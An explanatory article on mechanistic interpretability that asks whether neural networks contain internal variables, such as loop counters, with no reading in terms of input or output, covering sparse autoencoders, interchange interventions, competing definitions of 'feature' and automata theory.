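# Internal variables in neural networks that correspond to nothing in the input or output

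## Variables between input and output: background

A computation that turns an input into an output usually stores and uses other quantities along the way, called *internal variables*. For example, a person adding up figures carries digits from one column to the next, and a program searching a list keeps track of its place. Many internal variables describe something in the input or output, but some describe neither. The standard example of the latter is a loop counter, which records how many times a program has repeated an instruction.

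Neural networks, the systems behind current language models and image recognisers, also compute in steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which quantities a network stores at each step and what those quantities do. They often describe a stored quantity by the inputs that make it large, or by the outputs it makes more likely. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, objected that a loop counter inside a network would be hard to describe in either way. Whether networks contain such variables is an empirical question, and the kind of evidence that would settle it is easiest to see first in a program small enough to follow by hand.

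### A counter in a short program

The program below multiplies a number by 3, modulo 7, *n* times. "Modulo 7" means it keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 3 × 6 = 18 becomes 4.

```
v = x
i = 0
while i < n:
    v = (3 * v) mod 7
    i = i + 1
output v
```

The input consists of two numbers, a starting value *x* and a number of repetitions *n*. With *x* = 2 and *n* = 5 the running value *v* goes 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, 3, while the counter *i* goes from 0 to 5. At 5 the loop ends and the program outputs 3. Other starting values give other running values beside the same counter:

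| Counter *i* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* when *x* = 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| *v* when *x* = 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| *v* when *x* = 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

You cannot tell from the output 3 what *i* was when the program stopped. Each starting value of *x* from 1 to 6 reaches 3 after a different number of steps between 0 and 5, so *i* could have ended on any of those numbers. For example, *x* = 1 takes one step, *x* = 5 takes two and *x* = 4 takes three. The counter *i* also carries no information about *x*, since it passes through the same values whatever the starting value is, but the program needs it to stop at the right place.

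The counter *i* tracks how far the computation has got. After two steps it is 2, whether *n* is 3 or 300. At the end of a run *i* equals *n*, which is part of the input, so an observer who looked at the counter only at the end of many runs could easily mistake it for a copy of *n*.

### Where a neural network keeps its variables

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its *parameters* are numbers set during training that then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes between an input and the output, so they change with the input. The network computes them in *layers*, each of which takes the activations of earlier layers and produces new ones. A *forward pass* is one run from input to output.

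Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector, which each layer updates, is the *residual stream* at that token's position. A layer reads the residual stream and adds its result back in. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Each run is called a *forward pass*, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

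Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared studying a neural network to understanding a program from its machine code alone. The parameters correspond to the machine code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. A single neuron, or a direction in activation space, corresponds to a variable. A reader can make little sense of `y = x + 5` without knowing what *x* and *y* hold, which depends on how other operations use them. An engineer without variable names has to divide the memory into pieces that can be understood separately and then work out what each piece is for. Olah held that interpretability researchers face almost the same problem, and that solving it is arguably their central task.

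Ordinary programs contain many loop counters, so the comparison gives a reason to look for them in networks, but it isn't evidence that training produces them. Unlike the modulo-7 program, an ordinary transformer runs each of its layers once, in a fixed order and with separate parameters, so its architecture doesn't require a count of how far the computation has progressed.

If activations are memory, we need a way to divide them into variables. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each variable as a direction in the space of activation vectors. This is more general than treating each neuron, or entry of the vector, as one variable. If two variables with directions *W*₁ and *W*₂ are present with strengths *a*₁ and *a*₂, the activation vector is the sum *a*₁*W*₁ + *a*₂*W*₂. The best-known example comes from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man"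 from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen", as though the space had a direction for gender.

Researchers usually call such a component a *feature*, which is a part of the activations, usually a direction, that they treat as one unit of meaning. But they define the word in different ways. Elhage and colleagues often use it for the property of the input that a direction represents. They considered three definitions (any function of the input, a property that humans understand, and a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron) and wrote with the last in mind. Olah preferred a looser definition, in which features are whatever independent units the activations break down into. A loop counter easily fits Olah's definition, but it is "a property of the input" only if one stretches the phrase a good deal.

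Directions also have the advantage over neurons that a network can hold more of them than its vectors have entries. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five quantities in two dimensions. When the quantities were rarely present at the same time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, though they interfered with each other somewhat. They call this *superposition*. Where it occurs, one neuron takes part in several unrelated features, so reading a network neuron by neuron gives muddled results.

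A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for recovering the separate directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on activations collected from the first. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to small language models, the SAE takes an activation vector **x** and computes a list of strengths **c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary, *c*₁**f**₁ + *c*₂**f**₂ + …, and training minimises

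‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁,

where **x̂** is the rebuilt vector. The left-hand term is the error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term charges for the total size of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero, so that a few directions have to account for each activation. The dictionary can hold many more directions than the vector has entries. One entry of it, with its direction and its strength, is a *latent*. Neither term mentions what a latent means. In principle an SAE could devote a latent to a counter just as well as to a topic of conversation, and any trouble would begin when somebody tried to say what the latent stands for.

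### Three claims about a variable

To say that a variable corresponds to nothing in the input or output can mean several things, and one of them is certainly false.

Every variable in a deterministic network can be computed from the input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats both programs and networks as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that fixes each one from the others. Input variables depend on no other variable, no other variable depends on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. If the rules are deterministic and the dependencies never run in a circle, the equations have exactly one solution for each input, so the input determines every variable. A forward pass meets both conditions. (A language model may choose its next token at random, but only after the pass has produced the scores.) The modulo-7 program also meets them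 if "*i* after one step" and "*i* after two steps" count as separate variables. At any given step, *i* is then a function of the input, though an uninformative one, since after two steps its value is 2 for every input with *n* of at least 2.

Defining a "feature" as any function of the input would therefore include every internal variable. Olah found this definition unsatisfactory because it treats a detector for cars the same as a detector for "car and cat", although the first seems to pick out something real and the second an arbitrary mixture.

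*The variable has a short input or output reading.* An *input reading* is a short description of a variable as a property of the input, such as "the text is in Arabic". An *output reading* is a short description of what the variable makes the network output. Some variables have both. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active mostly on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the score of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect if the latent helps to complete words like "let's". The running value *v* in the modulo-7 program also has both readings. After two steps it equals 2*x* modulo 7, and one step before the end it determines the output, which is 3*v* modulo 7.

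This claim depends partly on the word "short". Anyone can describe any activation as a function of the input by writing out all the arithmetic that produces it, which may take billions of operations. Descriptions range gradually from "the text is in Arabic" to that full calculation, with no obvious point at which a description stops being a reading.

*The variable has only a role description.* A *role description* states how other parts of the computation set and use a variable. For example, the counter *i* starts at 0, goes up by one after each multiplication, and ends the loop when it reaches *n*. Every variable that affects the computation has a role description, including the apostrophe latent. The counter is unusual because it has no shorter or more familiar description as well. Smith's objection concerns variables of this sort in neural networks, and the evidence has to address them.

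It is hard to prove that a latent represents a purely internal variable. A researcher who cannot interpret a latent in terms of the input may have found such a variable, but may also have missed the interpretation or be looking at several variables that the SAE failed to separate. A convincing case must also explain what sets the variable and what depends on it. Cunningham and colleagues analysed latents by the text that activates them and by their effect on the output, and also traced which latents in earlier layers activate a given latent. Their example was a latent for text in parentheses, which predicts the closing parenthesis. That latent can be interpreted in terms of both the input and the output, but the same tracing would apply to a variable that corresponds to neither.

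### Token counters and iteration counters

Counters come up often in this subject, and the word refers to two different things. A *token counter* counts things in the text, such as the characters since the last line break. An *iteration counter* counts the computation's own steps, such as how many times it has applied an operation. A token counter's value can be interpreted as a fact about the input ("forty characters since the line break"), but the *i* of the modulo-7 program has no such interpretation, or none that still holds partway through a run.

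Smith judges whether a feature is internal by looking at a single forward pass. Smith classes a feature for "the *n*th item in a list" as an input feature, even though it goes up by one, like a loop counter, as the model writes each item. The model writes the items over many forward passes, so by the time it starts on the fourth, the first three are part of its input. Smith contrasts this feature with a variable for "apply this function *n* times" inside a single pass.

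The same problem can produce either kind of counter. Suppose a language model receives the modulo-7 problem with *x* = 2 and *n* = 5 and answers by writing "6, 4, 5, 1, 3". To stop after the fifth number, it needs some record of how many it has written. This record is a token counter, and a reader can check it against the text. Now suppose the model writes only "3", having done the five multiplications in successive layers of one forward pass, and some direction in the residual stream holds the number of multiplications finished so far. The text never shows this count, so the direction would be an iteration counter. Good evidence for token counters therefore does not establish that networks keep iteration counters.

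### Changing a variable to see what it does

A description of a variable's role implies what would happen if the variable had a different value, and researchers can test this in a neural network by changing the value. Evidence gathered without this test is weaker. A common alternative is the *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the network's behaviour. If the modulo-7 program kept a second counter that no instruction used, a probe could predict it just as easily as *i*.

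In an *interchange intervention*, an experimenter replaces an internal value in one run of a network with the value from another run and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two, store their sum at some location, and then add the third. To test this hypothesis, the experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6), copies the activations at that location, and pastes them into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the network uses it as hypothesized, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that activation patching, a widely used interpretability technique, is the same operation.

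The modulo-7 program allows the same experiment on its counter. Run it with *x* = 2 and *n* = 5 and pause after two steps, when *v* is 4 and *i* is 2. Set *i* to 4 and let the program continue. It now takes one more step instead of three, *v* goes from 4 to 5, and the output is 5. An ordinary run confirms the figure: with *x* = 1 and *n* = 5 the program arrives at *v* = 4 and *i* = 4 by itself, and also outputs 5. Each value that one might put into *i* at this point leads to a different output:

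| *i* set to | 0 | 1 | 2 (unchanged) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps still to come | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If overwriting a particular direction in a network's activations produced these six outputs, it would be hard to deny that the direction works as a counter at that point, even though the count appears in neither the input nor the output.

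Swapping a counter requires a different source for the new value than swapping a partial sum. In the addition example, the new value comes from the same location in a run on another input. The same swap would leave *i* unchanged, because *i* is 2 after two steps in every run that gets that far. The value 4 has to come from a later step. Researchers who swap only between inputs, always at the same layer, could therefore miss an iteration counter and conclude that the location has no effect.

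Real networks rarely match a hypothesis on every swap, so researchers keep score. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of a base input *b*, whose run receives the new value, and a source input *s*, whose run supplies it. With *N* possible inputs,

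accuracy = (1/*N*²) × the number of pairs (*b*, *s*) for which network and algorithm give the same output after the swap.

In practice, researchers test a random sample of pairs because *N* is very large. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses the score to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a network.

A network can answer every question correctly and still score below 100 per cent on this measure. Geiger, Wu and colleagues built one that computes "*p* and *q*" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons have the values 0.45*p* + 0.05*q* and 0.05*p* + 0.5*q*, and it outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. The hypothesis is that the first neuron stands for *p* and the second for *q*. To test this, we can copy the first neuron's value from the run on *p* = 1, *q* = 0, which is 0.45, into the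 run on *p* = 0, *q* = 1, where the second neuron's value is 0.5. Under the hypothesis, the output should now be "true", but the sum is 0.95 and the network outputs "false". Over both neurons and all pairs of runs, the accuracy is 81.25 per cent. Adjusting the weights slightly raised it to 100 per cent without changing the network's answers on the four ordinary inputs.

The 81.25 per cent score is less impressive than it sounds, because in this task a swap with no effect would still agree with the hypothesis on 75 per cent of pairs. For those pairs, the hypothesis predicts that the output stays the same. The modulo-7 counter is a stricter test. If an experimenter tried each of the six values equally often at a location with no influence, the output would stay at 3 and match the prediction one time in six. Judging an accuracy score therefore requires comparing it with the score for a location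 with no influence.

The experimenter also has to decide which numbers to put in. It is easy to set *i* to 4 in a program, but nobody knows beforehand which pattern of activations would mean "4" in a network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to use only values that actually arise in the model, as interchange interventions do. The pattern may also be spread over many neurons that serve other purposes. For such cases, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a search for a set of directions that behaves like the hypothesised variable, so that the swap exchanges only the part of the activations along those directions. Even when each value arises in the model, a swap can combine them into a state that the network never reaches on its own. In the two-neuron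 network, for example, no input produces 0.45 and 0.5 together.

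## Two views of what the parts of a network stand for

Interpretability researchers disagree about what it takes to explain a direction in a network's activations. One view, which we call the catalogue view, is that the direction stands for a property of the input or of the output the network is preparing, and that a long enough list of such properties would describe the whole network. The other, the role view, is that some variables get their meaning only from how the rest of the computation uses them, so the list would omit or mislabel them. Both sides mostly accept that networks store many of their variables as directions in superposition.

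### The case for a catalogue

The catalogue view starts from the fact that the number of states an activation vector can take grows exponentially with its length, so nobody could inspect them one by one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw no way to understand such a space unless it splits into independent parts that a person can understand one at a time. A hundred parts that are each on or off can combine in more than 10³⁰ ways, yet a hundred descriptions would cover all of them. Elhage and colleagues call this property *decomposability*, meaning that activations break down into features whose meanings do not depend on the values of the other features. They consider it more important than whether features are directions.

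Defining what counts as a part is harder. Elhage and colleagues offered three definitions of "feature" as working attempts, each with a known fault. The first counts any function of the input, so it includes arbitrary mixtures. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything networks learn before we do, such as a chemical structure that helps AlphaFold predict a protein's shape. They therefore prefer the third, which defines a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. Curve detectors meet this definition because they appear in one capable vision model after another. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular, and they warn against settling on any definition too early.

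Researchers adopted the word to name the recognisable things that some neurons and word-vector directions respond to, which is why these definitions all refer to the input. But apart from the definition that includes every function, they exclude any variable that cannot be described briefly in terms of the input, even if large networks store it reliably.

Bricken and colleagues tried to build such a catalogue for a transformer with a single layer, whose feed-forward block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of the block's activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. (They call a latent a "feature".) On their account, a dictionary helps to interpret a network if it meets three conditions:

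1. We can describe the inputs on which each latent is active, in a way that holds up on varied text.
2. We can describe what changing the latent does further on in the network, and this description fits with the one of the inputs.
3. The latents together account for much of what the block does.

In a one-layer model, only the output comes after the feed-forward block, so a latent that meets these conditions can be interpreted in terms of both the input and the output.

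### Reading a dashboard

For each latent, Bricken and colleagues published a page of examples and charts, which researchers usually call a *dashboard*. One of the four latents they examined most closely is number 3450 in a dictionary of 4,096.

To interpret a latent, researchers start with the text that activates it. They run the model over a large body of writing and record how strongly the latent activates at every token. They then display examples from the whole range of strengths, because many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to just one when researchers see only their strongest examples. Latent 3450 is active on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which suggests that it stands for text in Arabic script.

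Next comes a check of that reading against numbers. Arabic script occupies its own blocks of character codes, so a program can recognise it, and Bricken and colleagues gave each piece of text *s* the score

log( *P*(*s* | Arabic script) / *P*(*s*) ),

which is high when the text is much likelier in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active, about 620 times its normal share. The figure depends on strength. When the latent is barely active, only 25 per cent of the tokens are Arabic script, and when its strength exceeds 5, the share is 98 per cent.

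Latent 3450 also fails to activate on some Arabic text. In one sample, it did not activate on five instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), and another latent for Arabic script was active at exactly those places. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic character into several tokens, latent 3450 usually activates only on the last one. Over 40 million tokens, its activation strength has a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic-script score.

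The other half of the dashboard concerns the output. Multiplying the latent's direction **d** by the matrices that lie between it and the output gives

**d** *W*<sub>down</sub> π *L* *W*<sub>unembed</sub>,

one number for every token in the vocabulary. Here *W*<sub>down</sub> carries the feed-forward block's result back into the residual stream, π*L* approximates a rescaling step, and *W*<sub>unembed</sub> turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. A high number means that the latent makes that token more likely. For latent 3450 most tokens sit near zero, while a small separate group lies far above them and consists of Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them.

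Finally, the researchers subtracted the latent from the activations and ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic tokens got worse, and in one example its prediction of a full stop got better. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and held the latent at the highest strength they had observed. In tests of this kind, the text the model wrote matched their reading of the latent. The SAE's training did not use the model's output, so this agreement between what activates the latent and what it does is independent evidence for their reading.

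Bricken and colleagues chose latent 3450 partly because a program can recognise Arabic script. To see whether other latents were as easy to interpret, one of the researchers scored 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The scores reflected how confidently he could state an explanation, how specific it was, and whether the activating examples and the promoted tokens both fit it. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis. The median latent scored 12, and any score above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

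They also automated the test by having Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each latent from examples and then use it to predict the latent's strength on new text. Claude's predictions were much better for latents than for neurons. When it judged from the explanation whether a latent promotes a given token, it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing.

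These results support the catalogue view, but the model was unlikely to contain a loop counter, because the output of its feed-forward block goes straight into the scores for the next token and no later layer could read a count and act on it. Bricken and colleagues note that every latent they found can be understood by its effect on the output as well as by what activates it, and that one-layer models are particularly well suited to this kind of interpretation. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for evidence that interpretable latents also occur in deeper models.

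### Smith's argument

Smith works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and was training SAEs when *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* appeared in August 2024. The essay calls a direction in activation space an *atom* and reserves "feature" for what the direction represents. This distinction makes it easier to see that the catalogue view combines several claims.

The *linear representation hypothesis* has a weak form, in which atoms represent some or many of the features a network uses, and a strong form, in which they represent all or nearly all of them. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak form and calls the strong form speculative. The *monosemanticity assumption* is the separate claim that each atom stands for a single thing a person can interpret in isolation. The *strong feature hypothesis* combines this assumption with the strong form. If it is true, a large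 enough catalogue of features completely describes the model.

The part of the essay that deals with internal variables can be set out in four steps:

1. Suppose that a network does store its variables as directions in superposition. This tells us the format of the variables and leaves open what each of them stands for.
2. A variable can have a simple, separate role in a computation without mapping onto anything in the input or output. The counter of a for-loop is an example.
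3. The residual stream could hold variables like this, unless something restricts forward passes to shallow computations.
4. It would therefore be somewhat surprising if every feature had an interpretation in terms of the input and output, and a method that assumes one will have trouble with those that don't.

The point about format is hard to dispute. Elhage and colleagues expect networks to use directions because a neuron naturally produces a larger number the better its input matches a template, and because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. Both reasons apply equally to a count of completed steps and to Arabic script. Either half of the strong feature hypothesis could also be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions that people cannot interpret, or it might store interpretable concepts in a more complicated format.

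The counter is also uncontroversial as a claim about programs. Applying it to networks is an analogy, which depends on the claim that nothing rules out such variables there. Smith places the burden of proof on anyone who denies that transformers could hold internal variables, because it would be a very strong claim that transformers can only do shallow computations. This is a reply to the view that such variables are impossible, but it gives no estimate of how common they are. Smith concedes that the residual stream might not contain them and that every feature might turn out to be interpretable in terms of the input or output.

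The essay notes one exception, the "*n*th item in a list" feature, which counts across forward passes and so can be interpreted in terms of the input. Bricken and colleagues found simpler systems that work in the same way. One latent is active on words in capitals and makes an underscore more likely. Once the model has written the underscore, a different latent becomes active and makes another word in capitals more likely, so the model produces names like ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The state of this loop is in the text, so the network needs no hidden variable to keep it going, and each latent can be interpreted in terms of the input in the ordinary way. A language model could do a good deal of repetitive work like this, which somewhat weakens the analogy with ordinary programs, where a loop has to keep its counter in memory.

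Smith applies the objection to ordinary variables as well as exotic ones. Paraphrasing the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, Smith argues that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. Saying that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature" is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves out how the network sets that feature. One network might set it whenever the input contains an Arabic letter, while another might also respond to grammar. The two explanations would differ greatly even though the features shared a label. A role description is therefore useful even for latent 3450, which can also be described in other ways.

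Smith's essay also makes a separate argument about tacit representations. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith distinguishes explicit representations, such as a cell in a spreadsheet, from *tacit* ones, where a system behaves as if it knew something that no part of it encodes. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favours it, and its reasons may not be stored anywhere in the program. A catalogue of variables would miss these reasons because there is no variable to list. A loop counter is explicit, so it can be listed, but it is hard to decide what its entry should say.

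Smith later reviewed the essay and thought it should have been more confident, with the title "The strong feature hypothesis is wrong". His main objection is now a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He now considers this fatal to any version of the hypothesis that includes monosemanticity. A version that keeps atoms as the network's main internal format, without requiring that people can interpret them, seems to him more defensible, although he remains sceptical of it.

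The regress shows that an input reading is never a full explanation, but not that some variables lack an input reading. The review also cites no counter that anyone had found inside a forward pass, so it gives no new evidence to support its greater confidence that such variables exist.

### Features of intermediate processing

Other researchers define "feature" in a way that can include variables like Smith's. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations, and divide features into three broad kinds. Some describe the input, such as "apple" or "red area on green background". Others, such as "food and hunger", belong to intermediate processing, like the data structures in a conventional algorithm. The rest describe the output, such as "reach arm" or "open mouth".

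The examples come from an analogy with nervous systems, which have sensory areas, motor areas and areas in between. In an animal, the sight of an apple and an empty stomach might combine into "food and hunger", which then triggers "reach arm". Wattenberg and Viégas add that a single layer of a network may contain all three kinds of feature. They write that people often try to understand features through the input data, when those features may belong to the output or to hidden computation. For example, a researcher who looked only at the apple and the empty stomach could mistake "reach arm" for a feature that detects hungry animals near fruit.

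"Intermediate" is a broader class than the one Smith means. "Food and hunger" is between perception and action, but it has a short description in terms of what the animal senses, and a dashboard would probably reveal it. A loop counter would be harder to find, because the inputs that produce a given count may share only the fact that the program runs long enough on them. Finding intermediate features in a network would therefore not be enough to support Smith's argument. But Wattenberg and Viégas also mention a more extreme case, ID vectors that link items in a text, which they think might have no interpretation in terms of inputs, processing or outputs.

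Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the units of a network's representations that do not break down into simpler independent factors. They allow that a system capable of abstract reasoning may form features while processing information unrelated to the input, and they prefer a definition that does not depend on what humans can understand. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and remove meaning from the definition. They define a feature as any subspace of a network's representations (any direction or set of directions) and require separate evidence that it means something.

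A loop counter qualifies as a feature under some of these definitions and not under others:

| Definition of "feature" | Source | Would a loop counter qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Any function of the input | Elhage and colleagues | Yes, like every other internal variable |
| A property of the input that humans understand | Elhage and colleagues | No |
| A property of the input to which a large enough network reliably gives a neuron | Elhage and colleagues | Only if the number of steps completed is "a property of the input" |
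| An independent unit into which the activations break down | Olah | Yes |
| A unit of data that is useful for future computations | Wattenberg and Viégas | Yes |
| A unit that does not break down into simpler independent factors | Bereska and Gavves | Yes, if the network stores the count as one unit |
| Any subspace of the representations | Joshi and colleagues | Yes, if it occupies a subspace, but the definition assigns it no meaning |

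Some of the disagreement is therefore about words. Two people could agree on how a network works, yet one might say that all its features are properties of the input and the other that it may contain counters, because they use "feature" differently. The factual question is whether networks contain variables that play a role in the computation but can't be described briefly in terms of the input or output.

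### What the catalogue view can reply

A defender of the catalogue view can grant that internal variables are possible and ask how many there are. Smith's essay gives no number and no example from a real network, while there are many successful dashboards. If one latent in ten thousand were a counter, the catalogue would be slightly incomplete but still usable for most purposes. The omission would matter far more to anyone who hoped to certify a model as safe by checking every feature, since this requires a complete list.

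Another reply is that a latent may correspond to something in the input that nobody has noticed yet. Bricken and colleagues report that several latents made no sense to them at first and became clear on closer study. In their best example, the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits), and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule, but it turned out to respond to base64 strings that decode into readable text. Without that closer study, a researcher might have classified it as an internal variable. The example doesn't show how often closer study explains a latent, because there is no count of the latents that stayed obscure.

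The defender can also point to how much of a network's computation a dictionary captures. Bricken and colleagues replaced the feed-forward block's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. With 4,096 latents, the increase was 21 per cent of the increase caused by removing the activations altogether, so in their terms the latents recovered 79 per cent of the block's contribution. With 131,072 latents, they recovered 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advise considerable caution about these numbers because they expect a long tail of rare features to account for the rest, and because some of the latents mix several meanings.

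A bigger problem with these percentages, for the dispute about internal variables, is that they measure how well all the latents together rebuild the activations, including latents that nobody can interpret. A latent for a loop counter would raise the score as much as an equally useful latent for Arabic script. Supporting the catalogue view would require rebuilding the activations from the written explanations alone and testing how well the model then performed. Bricken and colleagues proposed such a test but judged the simple version too expensive, at $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens with 100,000 latents.

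### Who holds which view now

Few researchers openly defend the catalogue view in its strongest form. Elhage and colleagues did not want to commit to a definition of "feature". Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description, although they thought it telling that two models with different random starting values had developed nearly the same Arabic-script latent. Even in 2024, Smith was unsure whether anyone firmly held the strong feature hypothesis, but objected that research plans took it for granted, for example when they ranked latents by how well their activating examples could be explained.

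According to Smith's review, the hypothesis used to be extremely widespread among interpretability researchers and is much less so now. This is a critic's account, and the review offers no survey to support it. Smith also says people still find SAEs valuable for exploring models, but less so for finding the "ground truth" variables of the computation. His own team at DeepMind has published negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and given SAE research a lower priority. Those results could have many causes, however, and are weak evidence about whether models contain loop counters.

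In other comments, Smith argues against assuming that every state researchers want to study has a simple counterpart inside the model. Researchers have found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, but he sees no guarantee that a similar direction exists for other states, such as deception. He has since conceded that he may have underestimated the chance that one does.

Joshi and colleagues don't take a side on what features stand for, but ask what each kind of evidence can establish. A dictionary of latents, or an explanation that predicts when a latent is active, provides only associational evidence, which shows that two things occur together. Showing that a latent controls something requires an intervention. They list Bricken and colleagues' paper among those that describe associational evidence in stronger terms. This seems a little harsh in the case of latent 3450,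 because Bricken and colleagues did intervene on it, both by removing it and by holding it at a high value. The warning fits the automated scores better, and Joshi and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which such scores were high even for random structure. Bricken and colleagues had run a related check by scrambling their model's weights and training a new SAE on the result. Many of the new latents responded to a single token, and the researchers judged by inspection that the rest made little sense.

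Joshi and colleagues also describe a recent shift towards "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers judge methods by measurable success on a task and no longer try to explain behaviour through a model's internals. These researchers can leave the question of internal variables open until it affects a result.

### What remains in dispute

One disagreement is about whether we can work out which variables a network uses from its behaviour. The modulo-7 program could count down from *n* to 0 instead, which would put different numbers in *i* but leave the outputs unchanged. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence generally identifies an *equivalence class*, a set of explanations that the available tests cannot tell apart, and that new kinds of test can divide the set further. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with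 a magnet. If outputs were the only evidence, the question of whether a network contains a counter might have no definite answer. Intervening on the activations is a further kind of test, and how far it narrows the set of explanations is an open question.

It is also unclear whether training produces such variables. The analogy with programs and the success of dashboards are not enough to settle this without identifying such a variable in a trained network.

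The remaining dispute is whether a method that describes features one at a time could handle internal variables, if they exist. In principle, a catalogue of features could include the entry "number of multiplications completed so far". The description is short and clear, and the count means the same thing whatever the running value *v* is, as decomposability requires. Smith objects that nobody could write this entry by looking at the latent alone, because recognising the counter requires understanding the procedure it belongs to. If that is right, researchers would have to work out how some parts of a network fit together before they could label them.

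## When input-output behaviour fixes an internal variable and when it does not

A third view comes from automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that read symbols one at a time. Anything such a machine has to remember while it reads can be described in terms of past inputs and also in terms of future outputs. If networks worked the same way, every internal variable they needed could be described in both ways, though the descriptions might be long. This view holds up well for memory carried from one part of a text to the next, but it fails for the steps within one forward pass, which is where Smith's loop counter would be.

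### The Myhill–Nerode theorem

A machine reads a string of symbols and then answers yes or no. The strings that get a yes form a set *L*, called a *language*. At each step the machine is in one of its *states*, and the next state depends only on the current state and the symbol it reads, so the state is its only memory.

Take two beginnings of a string, *u* and *v*. A continuation *w* tells them apart if exactly one of *uw* and *vw* is in *L*. If no continuation does so, the two beginnings are equivalent:

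*u* ~ *v* if and only if, for every string *w*, *uw* ∈ *L* ⇔ *vw* ∈ *L*.

This relation sorts all beginnings into classes. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a machine with finitely many states can recognise *L* if and only if the number of classes is finite, and that the smallest such machine has one state for each class. Any two machines of that size that recognise *L* are identical except for the names of their states.

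One half of the proof shows that non-equivalent beginnings must lead to different states. If *u* and *v* lead to the same state, the machine behaves identically from then on, so every continuation gets the same answer after *u* as after *v*, and therefore *u* ~ *v*.

The classes depend only on which strings the machine accepts, so behaviour alone determines them. Each state of the smallest machine can therefore be described either by the beginnings that lead to it or by the continuations that the machine would accept from there. A larger machine may also store useless information, such as whether it has read an even number of symbols, and this can't be inferred from its answers.

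### Counting *a*'s against *b*'s

Let *L* contain every string of *n* *a*'s followed by *n* *b*'s, with *n* at least 1, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. The continuation "bb" completes "aa" but not "aaa". Similarly, *k* *b*'s complete a run of *k* *a*'s and no other run, so runs of different lengths belong to different classes. There are infinitely many lengths, so no machine with a finite number of states recognises *L*. If the input never contains more than 100 *a*'s, a finite number of states is enough.

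| Read so far | Continuations that earn a yes | The state in words |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, abb, aabbb, … | one *a* unmatched |
| aa | bb, abbb, aabbbb, … | two *a*'s unmatched |
| aaab | bb | two *a*'s unmatched, no more *a*'s allowed |
| aaaabb | bb | the same state as after aaab |
| aabb | only the empty string | complete |
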